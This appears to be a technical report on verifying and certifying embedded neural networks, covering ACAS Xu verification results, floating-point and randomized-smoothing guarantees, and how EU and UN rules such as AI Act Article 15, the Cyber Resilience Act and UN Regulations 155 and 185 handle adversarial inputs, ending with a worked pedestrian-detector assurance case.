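$$\text{for every } x \in R:\quad \min_{a \ne \text{COC}} s_a(x) < s_{\text{COC}}(x)$$

A verifier is a program that checks the property by searching for an input in $R$ where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Any such input is a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none exists, the property holds.

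At these speeds the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so if they are at the same height they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the drone about 7 metres sideways. Proving the property therefore rules out one absurd piece of advice but doesn't show that the drone avoids the collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of whether following the advice keeps the aircraft apart.

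### Bounding and splitting

Verification is difficult because ReLU makes each unit either active, with a positive value, or inactive, with a value of zero. Once the active units are known, the network is a linear formula, and finding its lowest value is easy.

Suppose a toy network has one input $x$, the scaled distance to an intruder, and two hidden units:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x-1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;1.2-x),\qquad m=1.5-h_1-h_2$$

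The output $m$ is the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for a turn. The property is that $m$ is positive for every $x$ from 0 to 2, which means the network always advises the turn.

The verifier first calculates the range of each hidden unit over the whole region. It then subtracts the highest values of both units from 1.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.7 for $m$. This bound is too pessimistic to prove anything. It combines the highest $h_1$, which occurs at $x=2$, with the highest $h_2$, which occurs at $x=0$. The verifier therefore splits the problem according to whether $h_1$ is active:

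| Case | Range of $x$ | Range of $h_1$ | Range of $h_2$ | Lower bound for $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before splitting | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.2 | −0.7 |
| $h_1$ inactive | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 0.3 |
| $h_1$ active | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 |

The margin is at least 0.3 in both cases, which proves the property. The verifier never had to split on $h_2$.

If the region runs from 0 to 3 instead, the lower bound for the active case falls to −0.7, and the verifier has to split on $h_2$ as well. For $x$ between 1.2 and 3, $h_2$ is inactive and the margin is exactly $2.5-x$. At $x=3$ the margin is −0.5, so the verifier has found a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input.

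With 300 units, there are $2^{300}$ possible combinations, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, good bounds eliminate most combinations. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about 10% of the units, the bounds settled all the others.

### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets a unit temporarily violate the ReLU rule, repairs the violation, and splits the problem into cases for that unit only after several repairs. In 2017 it could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods, but some proofs took days.

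Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how far the field has come since. The competition included 186 combinations of an ACAS Xu network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. One of the three was Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with an AI coding tool. Another was PyRAT, whose times appear in the table:

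| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | Proved for 41 of 45 networks, 2.7 hours each on average | Proved for all 45, 1.1 to 2.8 seconds each |
| Head-on intruder: no "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested, 11 minutes each on average | Proved for 42 of 45, counterexamples for 3, 0.5 to 3.3 seconds each |
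| Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | Proved in 50 hours | Proved in 10.3 seconds |
| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | No answer | Counterexample in 1.8 seconds |
| Nearby intruder after a weak right turn: strong left turn | Proved in 28 hours | Proved in 2.1 seconds |

Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, since PyRAT ran on a machine with a modern graphics processor. The three counterexamples for the head-on intruder come from networks for encounters in which the aircraft will stay safely separated in height for at least another minute, so they are not necessarily faults. Katz and colleagues had left those networks out. The counterexample for the strong turn is more informative because it shows that a property Reluplex could not decide is false.

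Networks that process images are harder to verify. The next table gives the results of the competition's overall winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Network | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts, 400 to 800 inputs | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector, images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Photograph classifiers trained to be verifiable | 27 | 11 | 22 |
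| Traffic-sign classifiers, images of 30 by 30 to 64 by 64 pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |

None of the verifiers proved any of the traffic-sign cases, even though some allowed each pixel to change by only one brightness level. These classifiers used extreme quantization, with most weights stored as +1 or −1, but this compression had not made them robust.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the network's size. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but in some of them only one pixel could change.

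Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it somewhat less accurate. In the competition's figures, one such classifier of small photographs labelled 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that changing each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels would not alter the correct answer. When engineers trained the same type of network for the standard limit of 8 levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

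### Writing down what must hold

A verifier can check only properties expressed in numbers, which is possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. It is still easy to choose the wrong property. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples for 35 of 36 networks, and the researchers then judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table, and they planned to correct it in the network by retraining.

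No formula defines which camera images contain a pedestrian, so researchers usually take a correctly labelled picture and try to prove that small changes to it don't alter the network's answer. Katz and colleagues tested this property on one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one point, they found an adversarial input when each input could change by up to 0.05 on the network's scale, and proved that none existed when the limit was 0.025. Such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one point, and a car's camera will almost never capture exactly the pictures that the engineers checked.

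The pixel budget also describes stickers poorly. A white sticker on a dark surface may change the pixels it covers by 200 brightness levels. A budget that allows this for every pixel also allows the attacker to replace most of the picture, and no useful network could pass. A better property lets only the pixels in a small area change, but by any amount. PatchCleanser takes this approach for traffic signs.

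Fog has the opposite problem, because it changes nearly all the pixels, but in a regular way. In a simple model, a pixel with brightness $I$ becomes

$$I' = tI + (1-t)A$$

where $t$ is the share of light that gets through and $A$ is the brightness of the fog. With $t=0.7$ and $A=200$, a black pixel rises to 60 and a pixel of brightness 200 stays the same. A budget of 60 levels per pixel would include this fog, but also countless patterns that look nothing like fog. It is more sensible to verify the network over a range of $t$ and $A$. The proof would then cover only uniform fog, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

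Researchers have tried the same idea for camera movement, but the ranges are still very small. In one set of competition cases, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples for six. Ladner and colleagues give example ranges of a 0.01 mm shift and a 0.00025 degree rotation, which are far smaller than the shaking of a camera in a moving car.

A proof about a network also doesn't show that the network's inputs are accurate. If an attacker transmits a false position for an aircraft, ACAS Xu may respond correctly to an intruder that doesn't exist. As with false glucose readings, the system needs some other way to check where its data comes from.

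### Proofs and the device's arithmetic

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer rounds its results, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from the computer that ran the verifier.

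In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this by building networks that detect the order or precision of the device's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Ordinary networks aren't built this way, so the result does not show that rounding often invalidates proofs. As with sponge poisoning, the attack matters most to a manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't fully trust.

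Verifiers can account for their own rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a mode that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the real-number result always lies between them. This mode works only on an ordinary processor, and users can switch it off for speed. Szász and colleagues proved that correct bounds on the real-number result don't guarantee correct bounds on what the device computes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this gap for one family of proofs.

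In the toy network, the verifier proved that $m$ is at least 0.3, which leaves some room for rounding error. If a device rounds each hidden unit to the nearest 0.25, each can be wrong by up to 0.125. The total error is then at most 0.25, so $m$ is still at least 0.05 and the proof still holds. If the device rounds to the nearest 0.5, the total error can reach 0.5. The network may still be correct, but the original proof no longer shows it. In a deep network, rounding errors pass from layer to layer and can grow.

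For a heavily quantized network, it is therefore safer to verify the integer version that the device runs. Integer arithmetic has the advantage that sums don't depend on the order of addition unless they exceed the available range, but each rounding step adds another nonlinear operation for the verifier to handle.

Rounding may already have affected published results. Reluplex reported that the property about the worst score held for only one of 36 networks, but the best verifiers in 2026 proved it for two. Katz and colleagues had warned that they could not guarantee correct results because they used floating-point arithmetic. A false counterexample very close to the limit would explain the difference, although a small change in the network files could too.

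The competition changed its rules because of such borderline cases. It used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must hold exactly to overturn another verifier's proof.

Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 in the competition's main track gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Some false proofs may have gone unnoticed, because the organisers can penalise one only if another verifier finds a counterexample. On 200 cases with small image networks, a verifier called ACT reported a proof every time, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these cases, but the designers of this test had already removed most cases with counterexamples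 that were easy to find, so any false proofs would be harder to detect. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces an exact proof with a statistical one, and it works for networks too large for a verifier. The device makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original picture barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the answer when a large majority of the copies agree.

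If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer has a probability of at least $p$ (more than one half), no change smaller than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

The device can only estimate $p$ from a sample. The table assumes that all the runs agree, that the guarantee has 99.9% confidence, that $\sigma$ is 0.25, and that a small processor needs 20 milliseconds per run:

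| Number of runs | Lower limit for $p$ | Guaranteed size $r$ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 20 seconds |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 3.3 minutes |

A camera that delivers 30 frames per second leaves time for only one run of the network per frame. Even with 100 runs, a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres before it had an answer. Energy use also rises in proportion to the number of runs, which rules the method out for most battery-powered sensors. Engineers can calculate guarantees for test pictures in a data centre, but these apply to the majority vote over many runs, not to a device that runs the network once.

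The guarantee also covers only small changes. With 1,000 runs, it covers a change of about 1.6 brightness levels in every pixel of a 96 by 96 greyscale image, but not turning a single black pixel white. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the images harder to recognise. At 99.9% confidence, up to one guarantee in a thousand may be wrong, which at 30 frames per second could mean nearly two wrong guarantees a minute.

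A device could save time by stopping once the first few runs clearly agree, but an attacker could keep it running by presenting ambiguous pictures, which is the same weakness early exits have.

Smoothing would take much less computation for a network as small as those in ACAS Xu. A thousand runs need about 13 million multiplications, which a processor that performs 100 million per second could finish in 0.13 seconds. But a verifier can check such a network exactly, so there is less need for a statistical guarantee.

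### What aviation authorities ask for

In a trained network, no particular line of code implements a requirement, so engineers cannot trace requirements through the code as aviation rules expect. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are therefore writing separate guidance for machine learning. Their main documents had reached the following stages by late 2026:

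| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal published in November 2025 |
| EASA's AI Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance that prepares later rules | Proposal published in June 2026 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983, by EUROCAE and SAE | Process standard for developing and certifying aircraft products that use machine learning | Draft opened for comment in August 2025, publication planned for June 2026 |
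| EUROCAE report on information security of AI systems | Assessment of security concerns | Draft, planned for the end of 2026 |

EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of aviation authorities in September. It wants applicants to define the system's purpose and the conditions in which it may operate. They must show that their data are suitable and representative, test the model's robustness, link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment, and monitor the system in service. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. EASA also expects a realistic role for the human operator, and warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough.

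The 2025 proposal covers only supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. An unmanned aircraft that followed a network's collision advice without supervision would probably fall into EASA's category of advanced automation, which is outside that scope. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation, but its September summary did not list one.

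Formal proofs fit this approach well where engineers can state the requirements in numbers. The competition's network for predicting wear of aircraft parts came from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace. Its properties require, for example, that a part's predicted remaining life stay within an expected range for given sensor readings. Seven verifiers decided all 62 cases.

An authority would still have to decide how far to trust the verifier. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output, and should otherwise meet a standard that matches the risk. The same principle would make sense for verifiers, given the wrong answers in the competition.

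It is unclear whether the joint standard was published on time. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026 while the draft was still open for comment under EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Supporting information was not due until mid-2027.

Security against adversarial inputs is only partly covered. EASA lists cybersecurity among the evidence that authorities should consider, and suggests asking how an operator will detect cyber threats and misuse after deployment. Its summary requires robustness in general terms, but does not specify an attacker's knowledge or budget, or set a maximum success rate for attacks. EUROCAE planned to cover information security in the separate report, which suggests that the joint standard will not cover it fully. An applicant could therefore test a network thoroughly against sensor noise and bad weather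 without testing it against an attacker who chooses the worst possible input.

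## What EU and UN rules require of embedded models

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, names adversarial examples. However, the article does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, and it will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, covers many other connected products, and United Nations regulations cover the cybersecurity of vehicles. These rules mostly require manufacturers to manage the risk of attack and let them choose the tests.

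### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many AI components that affect people's safety. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives the text with its amended dates:

| Paragraph | Requirement | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | What level is appropriate |
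| 2 | The European Commission must encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement | When these must exist |
| 3 | The instructions must state the system's accuracy and how the manufacturer measured it | Whether this includes accuracy under attack |
| 4 | The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, for example through a backup or fail-safe plan | Which faults to test |
| 5 | The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance | The attacker's knowledge, access and budget |

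The fifth paragraph of Article 15 requires manufacturers to take measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has a short, non-binding summary that omits "where appropriate", which makes the duty look slightly stricter than it is.

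Sponge poisoning fits this list, because the buyer receives a pre-trained network that an attacker has altered. Sponge examples fit less well, because the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, and a sponge example can leave every output correct. The paragraph's broader wording about performance probably covers them, since the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, and a heart monitor with a flat battery cannot do that.

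Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the article with machine learning research, which separates natural robustness to changes such as unfamiliar data from robustness against an attacker. On this reading, paragraph 4 covers a network that fails in fog, and paragraph 5 covers one that fails because of an attacker's sticker. Paragraph 4 is worded more strictly, because paragraph 5 only requires measures against attackers to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A stereo camera that misjudges distance both at a striped fence and at an attacker's pattern would fall under both paragraphs.

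The word "appropriate" lets the manufacturer decide much of what to do. Two makers of heart monitors could respond differently to the attack by Han and colleagues. One might encrypt the recordings and leave the network unchanged, arguing that nobody can now reach the signal. The other might retrain the network until the attack's success rate falls from 74% to 20%. Both could plausibly claim to have taken appropriate measures, and a hospital would struggle to compare the two devices. Article 13 helps a little by requiring the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer has tested, but the manufacturer still chooses which attack to test against. Nolte and colleagues found shortcomings in the provisions and wrote partly to inform the standards and benchmarks that should supply the missing detail.

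### Later dates and late standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk AI. For AI in regulated products, which includes most embedded models with a safety role, they now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as some biometric systems, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026.

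The delay was partly because the supporting standards were late. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies should have access to the standards and guidance before the requirements start. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised European standard can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so a standard for Article 15 could settle much of what "appropriate" means. But if the standard only required manufacturers to document a threat model and some tests of their own choice, it could leave the term largely undefined.

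The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standards. It is unclear how close the ones on robustness and cybersecurity are to being finished, but in July 2026 the EU still said that the preparation of standards was delayed. The amending regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with existing product laws, and to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on applying the two together.

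If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit before the 2 August 2028 deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A heart monitor launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 15, although medical device law would still apply. The exemption could discourage a manufacturer from retraining a vulnerable network, because the regulation does not specify whether retraining against a new attack counts as a significant change.

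### Cars, aircraft, medical devices and machinery

Annex I of the AI Act divides regulated products into two lists. The first, Section A, includes medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. Article 15 applies directly to an AI system in this group if the system is either a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside body to assess it.

Section B includes cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. Under Article 2(2), as amended, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 normally apply to high-risk AI in these products, so Article 15 normally does not. The articles that do apply classify the system, allow tests in real conditions, amend other laws and set dates.

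The AI Act's requirement on adversarial examples could still reach Section B products indirectly. When the Commission writes new technical rules for cars or aircraft, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The European Union expects the laws for each sector to include corresponding requirements "in due course", without giving a date. Taking a requirement into account is weaker than applying it, so the rules for some sectors may not mention adversarial examples.

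The 2026 amendments moved one group, machinery (including factory robots), from Section A to Section B. To avoid a gap, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

Medical devices stayed in Section A, but the AI Act's requirements for them could also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's matching requirements, including those in Article 15. EU medical device law requires protection against unauthorised access but does not mention adversarial examples, so it would be hard to argue that it matches the AI Act's protection against them.

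The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or optimises performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, a network that saves power in an implant is meant only to optimise performance, but if an attacker could make it drain the battery, the patient might need surgery. It should therefore count as a safety component, even though it makes no medical decision.

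### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. It excludes certified aviation products and products covered by EU laws on medical devices, motor vehicles and marine equipment. These exclusions take out many of the most dangerous systems, but the Act still applies to plate readers, doorbells, phones and factory robots. Consumer drones normally need no aviation certificate, so the Act should cover them too.

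Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess the risks, sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. They must also protect a product's essential functions against denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable by overloading it. This requirement covers latency attacks more clearly than Article 15 of the AI Act does.

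The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap for high-risk AI in connected products. A system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 15 covers adversarial examples in its cybersecurity paragraph, so the assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act may be the only one that deals with them. The manufacturer must still declare that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, which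 again raises the question of what level is appropriate. Medical devices cannot use this route because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes them.

### Adversarial weakness as a vulnerability

The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A neural network's susceptibility to adversarial examples fits this definition. The Act's preamble also lists adversarial attacks among the AI-specific vulnerabilities that manufacturers of high-risk systems should assess.

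The difficulty is that almost every neural network has this weakness. If each adversarial example counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no manufacturer could lawfully sell a camera that uses one. The Act avoids this by attaching its duties to narrower terms, which would probably apply to the attacks described earlier as follows:

| Term | Condition | Likely example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A cyber threat can exploit the weakness | A robot model that freezes when someone with its weights alters the camera image |
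| Exploitable vulnerability | An adversary could use it effectively in practical operating conditions | A consumer drone that flies towards a patterned umbrella |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission | Motorists who use a patterned wrap to evade plate readers on public roads |

The example of the motorists is hypothetical. Swearingen's test at Def Con was a public demonstration by a researcher, so a similar test in Europe would probably not trigger the reporting duty. The manufacturer would still learn of a weakness that may be exploitable, and from December 2027 that knowledge should affect whether it can sell new cameras without a fix.

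Manufacturers may rarely file reports even when motorists do use such patterns, because reporting requires reliable evidence and a successful hiding attack leaves no entry in the detection log. Attacks that cause false detections or long delays are easier to notice. The Commission plans guidelines on how the two Acts fit together, according to a document on IPEX, a platform where EU parliaments exchange documents. Those guidelines could usefully state when a model's weakness counts as exploitable.

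### UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 has been in force since 2021, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. It sets conditions for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle model. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) first requires the manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the processes it uses to find and handle risks. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, protect the vehicle against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing". The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections, focusing on the highest risks.

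After the sale, the manufacturer must still monitor vehicles for attacks until the last one leaves the road, deal with serious weaknesses within a "reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including debug ports left over from development and theft of a vehicle's software. An attacker could use either route to extract a model from a captured unit. The annex does not mention machine learning or adversarial inputs. A manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so it should include adversarial signs if it thinks they are relevant, but no clause requires a test against them.

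The annex's example of sensor manipulation is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, and the remedy it lists is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. That does not help against a camera attack that uses a printed sign, because the attacker never touches the car. The remedy suggested for falsified driving data, comparing data from different sources, would be more useful, for example if the car compared a speed-limit sign with its map.

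The annex covers overload in more detail. It lists denial of service through a flood of messages, either on the car's internal network or over its communication channels, and requires measures to detect such an attack and recover from it. Message floods are only examples, so the same entry could cover a projected pattern that floods a tracker with false objects. But the regulation sets no number of objects or time limit, so a manufacturer could satisfy the annex's wording by testing only message floods, without ever testing the tracker.

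### UN Regulation 185 on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN forum voted for regulations on fully autonomous driving systems, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global ones. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval, and a parallel technical regulation is for countries with other systems, such as the United States. Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

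In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expected the EU to adopt the UN regulation soon afterwards. Manufacturers would then need approval under it to sell cars that can drive themselves in at least some conditions. They would have to validate their systems in simulation, on a test track and on real roads, and authorities would check whether the test scenarios covered reasonably foreseeable conditions. Ordinary driver assistance, including most current sign readers, falls outside these rules.

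According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the regulation relies more on safety management, a safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument that the vehicle is safe) and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The published summaries mention no test against adversarial inputs or overload, and a compulsory one would not fit this approach. Whether an attack counts as "reasonably foreseeable" is therefore very important, and a sticker on a road sign would be difficult to call unforeseeable after a decade of published attacks on road signs.

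Governments are already discussing changes. In documents from autumn 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the United Kingdom noted that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment method. Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task. Such a model makes it hard to find the cause of an accident. It also has no separate tracker whose workload an engineer could cap, so defences that work between stages would need replacements.

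Another proposal would broaden the security problems that manufacturers are asked to report. Draft guidance would have asked them to report a "compromised" safety-relevant computer, but a change described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would cover any identified threat to such a computer. This matters for adversarial examples because a printed pattern can mislead a computer without compromising its software.

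### The duties for five products

The table applies the rules to one product from each group, as they should stand at the end of 2028 if the EU changes no more dates:

| Product | AI Act, Article 15 | Cyber Resilience Act | Other main rules | Duty to test against adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery system | Applies directly | Excluded | EU medical device law | Where appropriate |
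| Self-driving car | Indirect at most | Excluded | UN Regulations 155 and 185 | If the manufacturer's risk assessment includes them |
| Collision avoidance in a certified unmanned aircraft | Indirect at most | Excluded | EU aviation law | Robustness in general, with no set attacker |
| Factory robot arm | Through new machinery rules | Applies | Machinery Regulation | Depends on the new rules |
| Roadside plate reader | Probably not high-risk | Applies | National rules on police use | If the manufacturer's risk assessment includes them |

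Of the five systems, only the insulin system has a manufacturer that will have a direct legal duty explicitly covering adversarial examples. If an attacker can send false glucose readings over the radio link, encryption and a dose limit may well be an appropriate response, and the manufacturer might never test the prediction model itself. The US FDA's recommendations would allow much the same choice.

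The differences in reporting are harder to defend. A plate-reader company has 24 hours to warn the authorities about an actively exploited weakness, while Regulation 155 requires a carmaker to report once a year, "or more frequently if relevant". EU medical device law sets short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these start when a device has harmed someone or could have done so, not when an attacker has found a weakness. The shortest deadline therefore applies to the product least likely to injure anyone directly. Regulation 185 may narrow the gap for self-driving cars because it also requires reports of significant safety events.

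### General duties or specified tests

The best argument for general duties is that attackers adapt. PercepGuard, the tracking check for drones, missed almost every attack after researchers redesigned the patterned umbrella. A law that prescribed a fixed set of test patterns would encourage manufacturers to defend against those patterns, and amending a UN regulation takes far longer than making a new one. Fixed tests could also slow repairs. The Netherlands has proposed that carmakers manage AI through an organisational system, like the one for cybersecurity, partly to avoid tests for each product and a new approval for every model update.

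General duties also suit products with very different weaknesses. A test for adversarial stickers would be irrelevant to an insulin pump, and a limit on battery drain would matter little for a car.

The argument for specified tests is that an authority cannot easily refuse a product for failing to be "appropriate". A manufacturer can comply by testing against a weak attacker and reporting a low attack success rate. Results also vary so much with distance, angle, hardware and access to the weights that figures from two manufacturers may not be comparable. UN rules for automatic emergency braking already specify track tests with a pedestrian dummy, so vehicle regulators accept fixed tests where they can define the task. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the new rules for automated driving a beginning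 rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

An overload test is fairly easy to specify because the worst load depends mainly on the system's own limits. The tester can keep sending the tracker as many boxes as the detector can pass on until the tracker's memory is full, and measure the longest delay on the production hardware. The test should also check that a real pedestrian keeps a track throughout, since TrackShield met its deadlines partly by deleting real objects. The measured maximum would be much better evidence than an unexplained statement that testing was sufficient, although it would not prove that no longer delay is possible.

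A pass mark for adversarial inputs would be premature, because researchers cannot yet predict from digital tests which printed patterns will work. Regulators could instead require manufacturers to report what the attacker knew and had access to, how many patterns the testers tried, the distances and angles they used, and the results for the most effective pattern as well as the average. They could also require testers to know about the defence and try to get around it.

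Vehicle approval authorities could start testing for overload without a new treaty text. Regulation 155 already requires each authority to share its assessment methods and minimum performance levels with the others through a common database, and to do so again whenever it updates them. An authority that adopted an overload test would therefore have to share its method with the others.

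## A worked assurance case for a pedestrian detector

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Car engineers usually call it a safety case. Since EU and UN rules let manufacturers choose most of their own tests, they need such an argument to explain why those tests are enough.

This example is a hypothetical emergency-braking system for a human-driven car travelling in towns at up to 50 km/h. A camera delivers 30 frames per second to an automotive computer, which runs an 8-bit detection network and a tracker. A radar measures the distance and speed of objects ahead. If the radar finds an object on a collision course and the network finds a pedestrian in the same place, a conventional program applies the brakes.

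### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that the manufacturer wants others to accept, such as "the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres". Evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete assurance case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. In 92,592 test images of scenes within 50 metres, the final version missed 3.2% of pedestrians, well within the limit of 7%. This is good evidence of how SMIRK performs in the simulator, but it is weak support for using it on real streets because the test images contain only three different pedestrian figures, all in clear daylight on a rural road. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

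An argument can also fail because the test doesn't match the claim. Another SMIRK requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system misses a pedestrian at most once. The final version missed a pedestrian at least twice in 2.3% of sequences, more than the 1% the requirement allows. Borg and colleagues still counted this as a pass, because their results table applies a limit of 3%. An independent reviewer should catch such a mismatch.

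### AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK:

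| AMLAS stage | Task | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements depend on the network | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable limits | Miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m |
| 3. Data | Collect and check suitable data | 4,928 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian and 100 with other objects |
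| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it internally | 139,526 internal test images |
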